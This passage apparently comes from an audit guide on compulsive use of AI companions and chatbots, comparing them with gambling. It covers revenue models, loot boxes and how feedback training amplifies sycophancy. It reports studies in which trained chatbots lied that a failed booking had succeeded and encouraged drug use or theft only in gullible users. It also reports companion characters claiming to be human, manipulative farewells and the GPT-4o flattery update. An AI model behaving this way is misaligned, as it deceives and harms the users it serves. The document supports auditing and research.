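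Some characters also claim to be human. When Phillips asked several companions in November 2026 whether they were human, an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI replied that it was "quite human". That could be harmless role-play, since users presumably know that Wilde is dead. A character on another app, Nastia, claimed to be "fully flesh and blood" when asked directly, which is harder to defend. Another Nastia character said it was not quite human, and the assistant Pi said plainly that it was an AI. Because characters on one platform can differ so much, an auditor should test many of them.

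A short script can cover the main behaviours. The tester tells the character about a new human friend, a busy week ahead and an evening with another chatbot, then asks whether the character is human. Two raters mark each reply for jealousy, claims that the character needs the user, and attempts to discourage contact with other people. A warm remark, such as wishing the user a lovely evening, does not count as any of these.

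### Attachment or gambling

A VIP host and an affectionate chatbot can both remember the names of someone's children, write after an absence and seem hurt by a goodbye. But the host's friendship is a means of selling bets, while affection is a large part of what people usually want from a companion app. Rauh and colleagues also found that human-like qualities came up more often in favourable app-store reviews than in critical ones.

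Affection is a social reward, and research on attachment may explain its appeal better than research on slot machines. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory in the mid-twentieth century to explain the bond between children and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adult love. An attached person turns to a particular figure for comfort, feels distress at separation and doesn't readily accept a substitute.

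If people return mainly for an unpredictable reward, another character with the same pattern of replies should satisfy them nearly as well. If they are attached to the character, changing it should upset them even when the replacement is just as entertaining. Replika's history fits the second prediction. Rauh and colleagues note that users were distressed in 2023 after the company removed erotic role-play, although the app and the characters' names remained. However, those users had also lost a feature they liked, and people who complain in public may not be typical.

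An experiment by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues suggests that attachment and addiction research may both be relevant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they randomly assigned people to chatbots that sought a relationship to different degrees. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking chatbots became less enjoyable, but signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future both grew. Attachment theory would predict distress at separation, which Rauh and colleagues cite as one of the findings. But addiction researchers also distinguish "wanting" from "liking", because people can continue to want something after the pleasure has faded. Gamblers such as Mollie, who no longer played to win, may be an example.

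Strong attachment is probably uncommon among users. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of people aged 25 to 34 said they felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and that no other group had a higher rate. The article also mentions benefits, such as practice for people who find conversation difficult and company for lonely people. A test that reports only averages could therefore miss serious effects on a small group, or show an overall benefit that hides harm to a few.

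### Turning each feature off

A company can test a feature's effects by turning it off for a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. The company needs to measure how often people return, how much of their use was unintended, and how satisfied they are. Unintended use can mean minutes spent past a planned stopping time, or visits that people say they didn't mean to make. The table gives a preliminary interpretation of the possible results.

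| Return visits without the feature | Unintended use | Satisfaction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Unchanged | Falls | The feature was useful |
| Fall | Falls | Unchanged or rises | The feature was drawing people in against their wishes |
| Fall | Falls | Falls | People like the feature but find it hard to control |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The feature had little effect, or the test was too small to detect one |

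The memory test should use new customers, because existing users would notice losing the feature and might react to the loss rather than to having no memory. It should run for at least a few months so that memories can build up. At the end, the company can offer everyone a free month of a rival product. If people with memory are less willing to try the rival than people without it, but no more satisfied, memory is keeping them by making it harder to leave. For both groups, the company should keep running any safety system that looks across conversations.

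For proactive messages, the software can randomly send or withhold each message that its rules call for. This compares people who were in the same situation, such as three days of silence. For a cleaner comparison over several weeks, each user should stay in the group they were first assigned to. When people open the app, they can answer a brief question about whether they had planned to.

Such a test needs a large sample. Suppose 20% of silent users would come back the next day anyway, and the company wants to detect a rise to 22%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs about

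2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500 users

In this formula, 1.96 comes from the chosen significance threshold, 0.84 comes from the chosen chance of detection, 0.21 is the average of the two return rates, and 0.02 is the difference between them. A large app could recruit that many people in a day. An outside auditor couldn't, but could copy the Australian trial by paying a few hundred volunteers to turn off notifications or leave them on, though a trial of that size would detect only large effects.

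A test of personas should compare three versions of the chatbot: one that is polite and plain, one that is warm, and one that is warm but also expresses jealousy and need. The plain version should stay polite because people might leave a cold chatbot just because it seems rude. The comparison between the last two is the most important. If expressions of need increase visits and unintended use without making people any happier, the company can remove them and keep the warmth. Only new users should take part, since a sudden change in a familiar character could cause distress, and the researchers should stop the test for anyone who seems to be getting worse.

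Kirk and colleagues published a test of this kind for personas, but they varied how strongly a research chatbot sought a relationship rather than switching off a feature in a commercial app. Neither inspection of companion apps tested memory or notifications. Companies often run such comparisons before they launch a feature, so an auditor should ask for the results, including any measures of satisfaction or regret. If a company measured only return visits, it can't tell whether users found a message useful or unwelcome.

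## Examining how the company earns money from use

A slot machine makes money on the average spin, while a chatbot sold for a flat monthly fee costs its company money with every reply. How a company charges therefore affects whether it has a reason to prolong use. An auditor should find out how the company charges before judging why a product has a particular feature.

### How gambling revenue grows with play

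Every bet carries an expected loss for the player, which is expected income for the operator. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analysed records from 139,152 British accounts for the year ending in June 2019. The seven operators kept 4.2% of the money staked on slots, casino games and bingo, and 8.7% of the money staked on betting. At the lower rate, someone who stakes £70,000 in a year loses about £2,900 on average. A player can stake that total with less money by betting the same money many times.

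The researchers included extra accounts of frequent players, then weighted the results to represent all 10.23 million accounts. The 1% of customers who staked the most supplied 37% of revenue, the top 5% supplied 67%, and the top 20% supplied 89%. The least active half supplied about 0.5%. By comparison, research on 339 American companies found that the top 20% of customers supplied 67% of revenue on average.

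These records can't show who had a gambling problem. Forrest and McHale cite evidence that only 7 to 12% of gamblers who exceed suggested safe limits experience harm. They also saw each account separately, so they could not tell whether a customer was losing money elsewhere.

### How much comes from people with gambling problems

Researchers usually estimate this share by surveying the public. They use a questionnaire to identify people with gambling problems, ask everyone what they spend, and work out how much of the total comes from that group. The table compares estimates for Connecticut (reported by CT Mirror), Finland (from the systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm*), and Australia (from the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Gambling activity in Australia*).

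| Place | People with gambling problems | Their share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 1.8% of adults | 21.5% |
| Finland | 2.8% of gamblers | 18.8% |
| Australia | 17% of regular gamblers | Over 40% of regular gamblers' spending |

The share of gambling revenue that comes from problem gamblers depends heavily on the product. In Connecticut, it ranged from 12.4% for lotteries to 51% for sports betting. It also depends on whether the count includes people who are only at risk of a problem. Adding that group, 4.9% of Connecticut adults, raises the share from 21.5% to nearly 71%. Connecticut Public's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) puts the share at 90%, but that figure also includes people at risk, though the headline mentions only problem gamblers.

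All these estimates are rough. Gemini Research surveyed 5,259 adults for the State of Connecticut (2024), added an online panel of 2,847, and obtained revenue data from operators. In the main survey, 1.8% is only about 95 people. Connecticut's gamblers spent an average of $4,047 a year, but the median was $413, so a few large answers can change the total considerably. People also remember their gambling poorly. In an Australian study that Forrest and McHale describe, only 4.1% of 514 online bettors could state their result for the past 30 days to within 10%. Williams and Wood (2007) likewise warned that the spending people report does not match actual revenue. Britain's Gambling Commission has no estimate, according to *Casino revenue from problem gamblers*, its reply to a freedom-of-information request.

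Heavy spending and problem gambling overlap only partly. In the Finnish survey, 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending, and 29% of these heavy spenders had a gambling problem. An auditor who finds that a chatbot company relies on a few heavy users has reason to study them, but can't assume that their use is compulsive.

### What extra use is worth to a chatbot company

Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of chat adds computing costs but no direct income. Advertising brings in more money as people chat more, and so do message credits, which users buy in advance and spend as they chat.

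Suppose each reply costs half a cent in computing, a light user sends 200 messages a month, and a heavy user sends 3,000. The company could charge $10 a month, earn 4 cents from an advertisement after every fifth message, or charge 2 cents a message. The table counts only computing costs.

| Revenue model | Monthly margin, light user | Monthly margin, heavy user | Gain from one more message |
|---|---|---|---|
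| Flat fee | $9.00 | −$5.00 | −0.5 cents |
| Advertising | $0.60 | $9.00 | 0.3 cents |
| Message credits | $3.00 | $45.00 | 1.5 cents |

The advertising result depends on how much each advertisement earns. At 2 cents instead of 4, the company would lose $3 a month on the heavy user. Computing is a large cost in practice. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its estimated computing costs at more than $9 billion.

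A flat fee doesn't remove the incentive to increase use, because people who use a product more may be slower to cancel. Suppose each subscriber sends 500 messages a month, which leaves a monthly margin of $7.50 per subscriber, and 10% of subscribers cancel every month. The average subscription then lasts ten months (1 ÷ 0.10) and earns $75. If a new feature raises use to 800 messages, the monthly margin falls to $6. But if the feature also halves the cancellation rate to 5%, the average subscription lasts 20 months and earns $120. An auditor should ask for cancellation rates by level of use, and for any forecasts that link the two.

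Many subscriptions have usage limits, so a longer conversation can lead a user to buy a more expensive plan. One user told Hiniker and colleagues that arguments with a companion quickly used up the free messages, and "then you have to pay".

### Which chatbots carry advertising

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the advertisements would appear below answers on the free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month, but not on the Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise plans. OpenAI said it would not show advertisements to users it believed were under 18, or near topics such as mental health and politics.

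In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising income at an annual rate of $1 billion. By October, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the annual rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak day for online shopping. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business, as the company expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

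Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements on its other services, so a chatbot can support advertising without displaying any. When Rauh and colleagues tested the companion app HiWaifu in November 2025, it played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. Because these policies can change quickly, an auditor should check each plan with a new account.

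Goutbeek (2026) argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that advertising will push chatbots the way it pushed social media. Advertisers pay for attention and precise targeting. An affectionate, agreeable chatbot can supply both, because people spend longer with it and tell it more. Attachment also makes them reluctant to switch to a rival. The way ChatGPT selects advertisements gives this argument some support. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model uses several turns of conversation to infer what the user wants, and an auction then decides which advertisement to show. A longer conversation could therefore make each advertisement worth more and leave room for more of them.

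Goutbeek's argument is a prediction based on incentives and does not show that advertising has changed ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI also has reasons to resist pressure from advertising, since most of its income comes from other sources and users may leave if they stop trusting the answers. Goutbeek replies that Facebook also made reassuring promises, which weakened as its commercial incentives grew.

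### Streaks, coins and paid intimacy

Companion apps have borrowed several money-making methods from video games. Daily rewards and streaks encourage people to return, which gives the company another chance to sell them something. Linky, for example, put its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users who collected it were likely to see the paid plans each day.

All five apps that Rauh and colleagues inspected had an in-app currency, such as coins or gems. Users buy it with real money and spend it on clothes for the character, better replies or pictures. Pricing items in gems makes it harder to notice how much they cost, and can leave users with gems they can't spend without buying more. If gems come in packs of 100 and an outfit costs 70, the buyer has 30 left and needs 40 more for a second outfit. An auditor should convert every price into money and record how much currency is left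 over after typical purchases.

With paid intimacy, the company charges for closeness, for example by selling romantic conversation or gifts that raise a relationship level. Replika showed the user's character behind its subscription screens, and the character reacted happily when the user bought things for it. Hiniker and colleagues point out that a company can also profit from a character's apparent needs by selling gifts that seem to meet them. Someone may enjoy buying a gift for a character, just as players enjoy decorating a house in a video game. The concern is greater when the character asks for the gift or seems hurt without it. An auditor can test for this by having one account buy gifts and another refuse them, then having raters compare the character's warmth without knowing which account is which.

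### Loot boxes

A loot box is a video game package with random contents, which players often buy with real money or a currency that real money can buy. Linky's version let users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity, and its game centre also included slot machine mini-games. Unlike varied chatbot replies, the card draws clearly follow a variable-ratio schedule.

The average cost of a rare card is misleading by itself. If a draw costs 50 cents and has a 1% chance of success, the card costs $50 on average. But 37% of people who spend $50 on 100 draws will not get the card (0.99¹⁰⁰), and neither will about 5% of those who spend $149. An auditor should ask for the odds, check them against a large number of draws, and find out whether they change with a user's spending.

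People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more gambling problems. David Zendle and Paul Cairns found this in a 2018 survey of 7,422 gamers, and a 2021 meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.26. At that level, one measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other (0.26²).

Researchers disagree about why loot boxes are linked to gambling problems. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling, people who already have gambling problems might be drawn to loot boxes, or a trait such as impulsiveness might encourage both. Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark followed 415 young adults who did not gamble and reported in 2023 that those who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to start gambling within six months. This fits the first explanation, but an unmeasured trait could produce the same result. Zendle studied players of *Heroes of the Storm*,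 a game that removed its loot boxes, and found that problem gamblers then spent less on it. That suggests loot boxes had attracted their spending, but the sample was small, and the finding doesn't show that loot boxes caused their gambling problems.

A company may therefore profit from people with gambling problems even if its product did not cause those problems. But these studies are about video games, and someone who buys cards in a companion app may have different motives.

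### Metrics, bonuses and the heaviest users

An auditor should ask which metrics the company uses to decide feature launches and staff bonuses. Launch records are better evidence than a general description of the company's values. The auditor can request the results of the last 20 product experiments, the main metric the team chose before each one, and the decision that followed. Cases where a feature increased use but made users less satisfied are particularly useful. If the company launched most of those features, use probably matters more to it than its stated goals suggest. A bonus plan that ties a manager's pay to daily active users can show the same thing.

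The company should also rank users by messages or minutes and report what share of revenue comes from the top 1%, 5% and 20%, as Forrest and McHale did with stakes. If 5% of users in the earlier example are heavy and the rest are light, the heavy users supply 5% of revenue under the flat fee, but 44% under either advertising or message credits.

The company should rank users separately by spending, because someone who chats briefly may still buy hundreds of random cards. Both rankings should cover a full year, since one expensive month may be unusual, and should combine each person's accounts where possible.

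Fiedler and colleagues (2019) treat the share of revenue from problem gamblers as a possible indicator of whether a gambling game benefits or harms society. The equivalent for a chatbot is the share that comes from people who use it compulsively. A company could estimate this by surveying users at each level of spending and, with their consent, matching their answers to billing records. That would avoid relying on people's memory of what they spent.

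### Checking what companies say

In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would put user trust ahead of revenue. Outsiders can check some of these statements with test accounts. They can see which plans carry advertisements, whether the advertisements are clearly labelled, and whether they appear in conversations about mental health. They can also ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertising and check whether the answers favour advertisers.

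Outsiders can't confirm the statement about time spent without internal targets and experiment results. The statement is also narrow, because a company could avoid optimising for minutes while still trying to increase daily visits, messages or renewals. An auditor should ask about each of these. When OpenAI expanded its advertising trial in March, its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) cited stable consumer trust, low dismissal rates and more relevant advertisements. None of these measures shows whether people stayed longer than they intended.

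Even without internal records, an auditor can look for signs that revenue affects a chatbot's behaviour. One test is to give the free and paid versions the same tasks, then compare how many messages each task takes and how many replies end with an unnecessary question. A difference could also come from a weaker model on the free plan, so the auditor should ask which model each plan uses. For companion apps, testers can run the same scripted chat with a full message allowance and with one that is nearly used up. If the character starts more arguments or makes more intimate promises when the allowance is low, the auditor should ask the company whether the chatbot receives the user's remaining message count.

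## Checking whether training on user feedback rewards compulsive use

Most of a chatbot's conversational habits come from training, unlike a streak or a coin shop, which developers add deliberately. Training on user feedback adjusts a model to produce more of what users rate highly, choose or respond to. If users tend to reward flattery, or the company counts every extra message as a success, training can strengthen behaviour that keeps people chatting even though nobody planned it. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't necessarily cause compulsive use, so an auditor has to check what the training rewards and, separately, whether people use the product more than they intend.

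### From feedback to a trained chatbot

After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company next trains the model on ideal responses from people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and software rates them using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

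Some reward signals come from comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. Others come from ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars. Behaviour can also serve as feedback without anyone giving an opinion. For example, the software can record whether the user sent another message, asked for a different reply or came back the next day.

Developers use this feedback to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score, r. For comparisons, they commonly use this formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

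P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If A scores one point more than B, A has a 73% chance of winning. The software adjusts the scores until the formula's predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The last step is to train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. A chatbot that pursued the score alone could drift into odd text that fools the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as its replies become less like those of the starting model. A number called β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best trade-off between score and penalty gives each reply a new probability:

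new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. A small β makes the penalty weak, so the scores can change the chatbot more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), like some other papers, uses the reciprocal of this β, so a β of 0.1 here is 10 in its formula.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

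Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its replies, and flattering replies win 60% of comparisons with plain ones. The odds of a flattering reply winning are 1.5 to 1 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), which corresponds to a score gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.405 ÷ 0.1), or about 58. The starting odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are 58 to 9, and the chatbot flatters in about 86% of its replies.

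Raters chose against flattery four times in ten, but training maximizes the average score instead of reproducing that split. In this example a flattering reply always scores 0.41 more than a plain one, so only the penalty stops the chatbot from flattering every time. The table shows how the result depends on the raters' preference and on β, again starting from 10%.

| Comparisons won by flattering replies | Flattery after training, β = 1 | Flattery after training, β = 0.1 |
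|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 11% | 20% |
| 55% | 12% | 45% |
| 60% | 14% | 86% |

The top row shows that the same process can remove almost all flattery if raters slightly prefer plain replies. Small changes in who the raters are, or in what the company asks them to look for, can therefore have large effects.

The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to 37%, and if it never did, the training would have no flattery to amplify.

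Companies can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot, which an auditor who asks only about training could miss. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the software sends the user the one with the highest score. If 10% of candidate replies were flattering and a flattering reply always outscored a plain one, users would get a flattering reply 34% of the time with four candidates (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% of the time with 16.

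### What the simple model leaves out

Real flattering replies don't all get the same score. Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering replies with extremely high scores can increase flattery under strong training, even if flattering replies score lower on average. Conversely, raters may prefer agreement in most pairs but reject it so firmly in a few that agreeing replies score lower on average. The formula also assumes unlimited feedback and perfect training, and a company may combine several conflicting signals.

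Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

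Feedback from users may be more biased than feedback from paid raters. With a thumbs-up button, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, and people who hold a mistaken belief are likely to favour a reply that agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this will make chatbots more sycophantic, but they did not test it.

### Early evidence that people reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also often went along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though they could name the right one when asked.

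The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

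In the simple model, with a β of 0.1, a six-point edge (a 56% win rate) would raise flattery from 10% to about 55%. In practice, reinforcement learning with the reward model for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy, while choosing the best of several replies reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Human preferences therefore probably contribute to sycophancy, but they are not the only cause.

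### Rewarding longer chats and warmer replies

Chai's 2023 experiment openly rewarded engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* treats a reply as engaging if the user kept chatting afterwards, which the software could record without asking users. The company trained reward models on these records and used them to pick the best of four candidate replies, without retraining the chatbot itself. The three reward models had quite different effects in the thirty-day test.

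| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user would continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user would not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened chats the most did the least to bring people back. In other tests, the best versions lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The researchers assumed that people who stay longer are enjoying themselves, but did not ask users whether they had stayed longer than they wanted to.

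A signal like this can't distinguish a user who is absorbed in a chat from one who is being kept from leaving. In the farewell experiment, most people who replied to a manipulative farewell only repeated that they were leaving. The simplest version of Chai's signal counts any reply from the user as success, so it would count "I said I have to go." Yet among the five companion apps that used manipulative farewells, Chai had the lowest rate. This is a reason not to assume from the signal alone that it is harmful, but it doesn't show that the signal is harmless, because Chai may have changed its training by the time these rates were measured.

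*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart, or "Love", reaction. Only about one message in a thousand got one. Meta then trained versions of the chatbot with different weights on this signal, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned real users to them.

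The version with the heaviest weight received 28% more hearts, mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual company, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Users had often given hearts to messages that ended a conversation pleasantly, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the heaviest weight. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary chatbot.

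Training on user feedback can therefore shorten conversations as well as lengthen them. Neither company had to write a rule about goodbyes or questions for its feedback signal to affect them, so an auditor needs to know which signal a company uses.

### Learning to manipulate a few users

A chatbot can also learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users tended to give bad ratings if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

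In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Most of the simulated users gave good ratings for sound advice, but 2% gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The researchers included hints in these users' backgrounds that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in that group but still gave the others appropriate advice.

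Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the change. When only 2% of users were affected, the tests showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the test scores. The researchers also had another model filter out bad conversations before training. That stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

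These experiments involved no real people, and the models were small even for 2024. They show that training can teach a model to single out a vulnerable minority if its members reward harmful replies and leave clues about who they are, but not how many real users do so. This matters for compulsion because people who use a chatbot compulsively may also be a small group with recognisable habits. If a dependent user rewards pleading and others dislike it, the highest-scoring policy is to plead only with the dependent user.

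### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

OpenAI later explained that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

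Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The users' approval was poor evidence that the update was safe, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of approval.

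Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's account was an early assessment of several changes made together, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. The company published no figures on whether people used ChatGPT for longer during those days, so the episode is evidence about sycophancy but not about compulsive use.

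### How sycophantic replies affect users

Later experiments tested what sycophantic replies do to people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

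The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. The sycophantic chatbot made people about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. It also increased their stated wish to return by about half a point on a seven-point scale, according to the 2025 preprint. In a separate experiment with written replies, a warm, human-like style did not change the effects of sycophancy on people's judgement, so a company probably can't solve the problem by making its chatbot sound colder.

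A wish to return after one conversation might fade, so Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. People given a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those given a neutral one, and this feeling grew. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), but they did not spend less time with other people. In a further study, 500 people tried three chatbot styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

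Flattery doesn't seem to make individual conversations longer. In the user studies for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a strongly sycophantic chatbot higher for respect than an objective one (4.47 vs. 3.66 out of 5), but exchanged fewer messages with it (an average of 3.28 vs. 3.57). Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues found in another experiment that people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough.

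There is good evidence that people like sycophantic replies and say they would come back for more, but none of it shows that people returned against their own intentions. In the three-week study, for example, participants chatted every other day because the researchers asked them to. An auditor can report sycophancy as a fault in its own right, but needs separate evidence to call it a compulsion feature.

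### How training differs from slot machine design

Slot machine designers choose features such as clustered blanks and can test them on players, whereas a chatbot developer may choose only a training signal. Training then reinforces whatever behaviour produces more of that signal. Meta's researchers, for example, ended up with a chatbot that kept saying goodbye, which they had not asked for. Intent is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature exists, though a company is still responsible for choosing the signal and checking the results.

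Training can also teach a chatbot to adapt its behaviour to each user. The chatbot can respond to clues in the conversation itself, and memory gives it more of them. By contrast, the slot machines in the Ontario study drew every result at random, whoever was playing, and casinos personalise mostly outside the game, for example through VIP hosts.

Inspection is harder as well. Nevada could question how Universal's software chose which losing symbols to display, because the software used a table. A habit learned in training has no such table. It is spread across the model's internal numbers, of which Meta's chatbot had about 70 billion, so an auditor has to infer it from behaviour. The law may not fill this gap, since the EU's proposed KIDS Act does not expressly address model training, as Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

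### The benefits of feedback and the tests for sycophancy

Companies have good reasons to train on feedback. It teaches a model to follow instructions, and the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues studied rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement. With each of Chai's three reward models, the share of replies that users regenerated fell by about 8%, which suggests the replies were better. A ban on user feedback would also remove a useful source of complaints.

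A company can instead correct the reward by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.41 from the score of flattering replies would keep flattery at 10%. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, because it can be implicit and training may exploit the detector's errors.

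Laboratories also test for sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding such tests to its launch process and would block launches over behaviour problems, even when user tests looked good. An auditor should ask for the latest results for the exact version on sale, since results for an earlier model may no longer apply.

Recent results show that the problem remains in openly available models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Models that had been through only the first stage rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely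 held ones. These results don't give a rate for closed products such as ChatGPT, but they show that an auditor should test the finished chatbot rather than the base model.

One test score is not enough to check for sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring it in earlier research and noted that studies had not checked how people perceive the replies. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations. A program reading only the replies identified the kind correctly just 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly. Fixing one kind may therefore leave another in place.

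An audit should include at least three tests. In the first, the auditor challenges the model's correct answers. In the second, the auditor asks for feedback on the same work with and without a claim that the user wrote it. In the third, the auditor describes a personal conflict in which the user is clearly at fault. The auditor should report each result separately.

### Listing every signal

The audit of training begins with a complete list of the signals the company uses to train the chatbot, choose between candidate replies and decide whether to launch an update. For each signal, the company should state who supplies it, how soon after the reply it arrives, and how much weight it has. A signal that never enters training can still shape the product if managers launch only the versions that raise it. In its 2025 account, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the measures it examines in tests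 on users before a launch.

| Signal | What it may reward besides quality | What to ask the company |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' comparisons | Agreement and a confident tone | What do the instructions tell raters about flattery? |
| Thumbs-up or heart | Warmth, praise and pleasant endings | Do honest corrections get fewer? |
| Continued conversation | Teasers, needless questions and pleading | Do messages sent after a goodbye count? |
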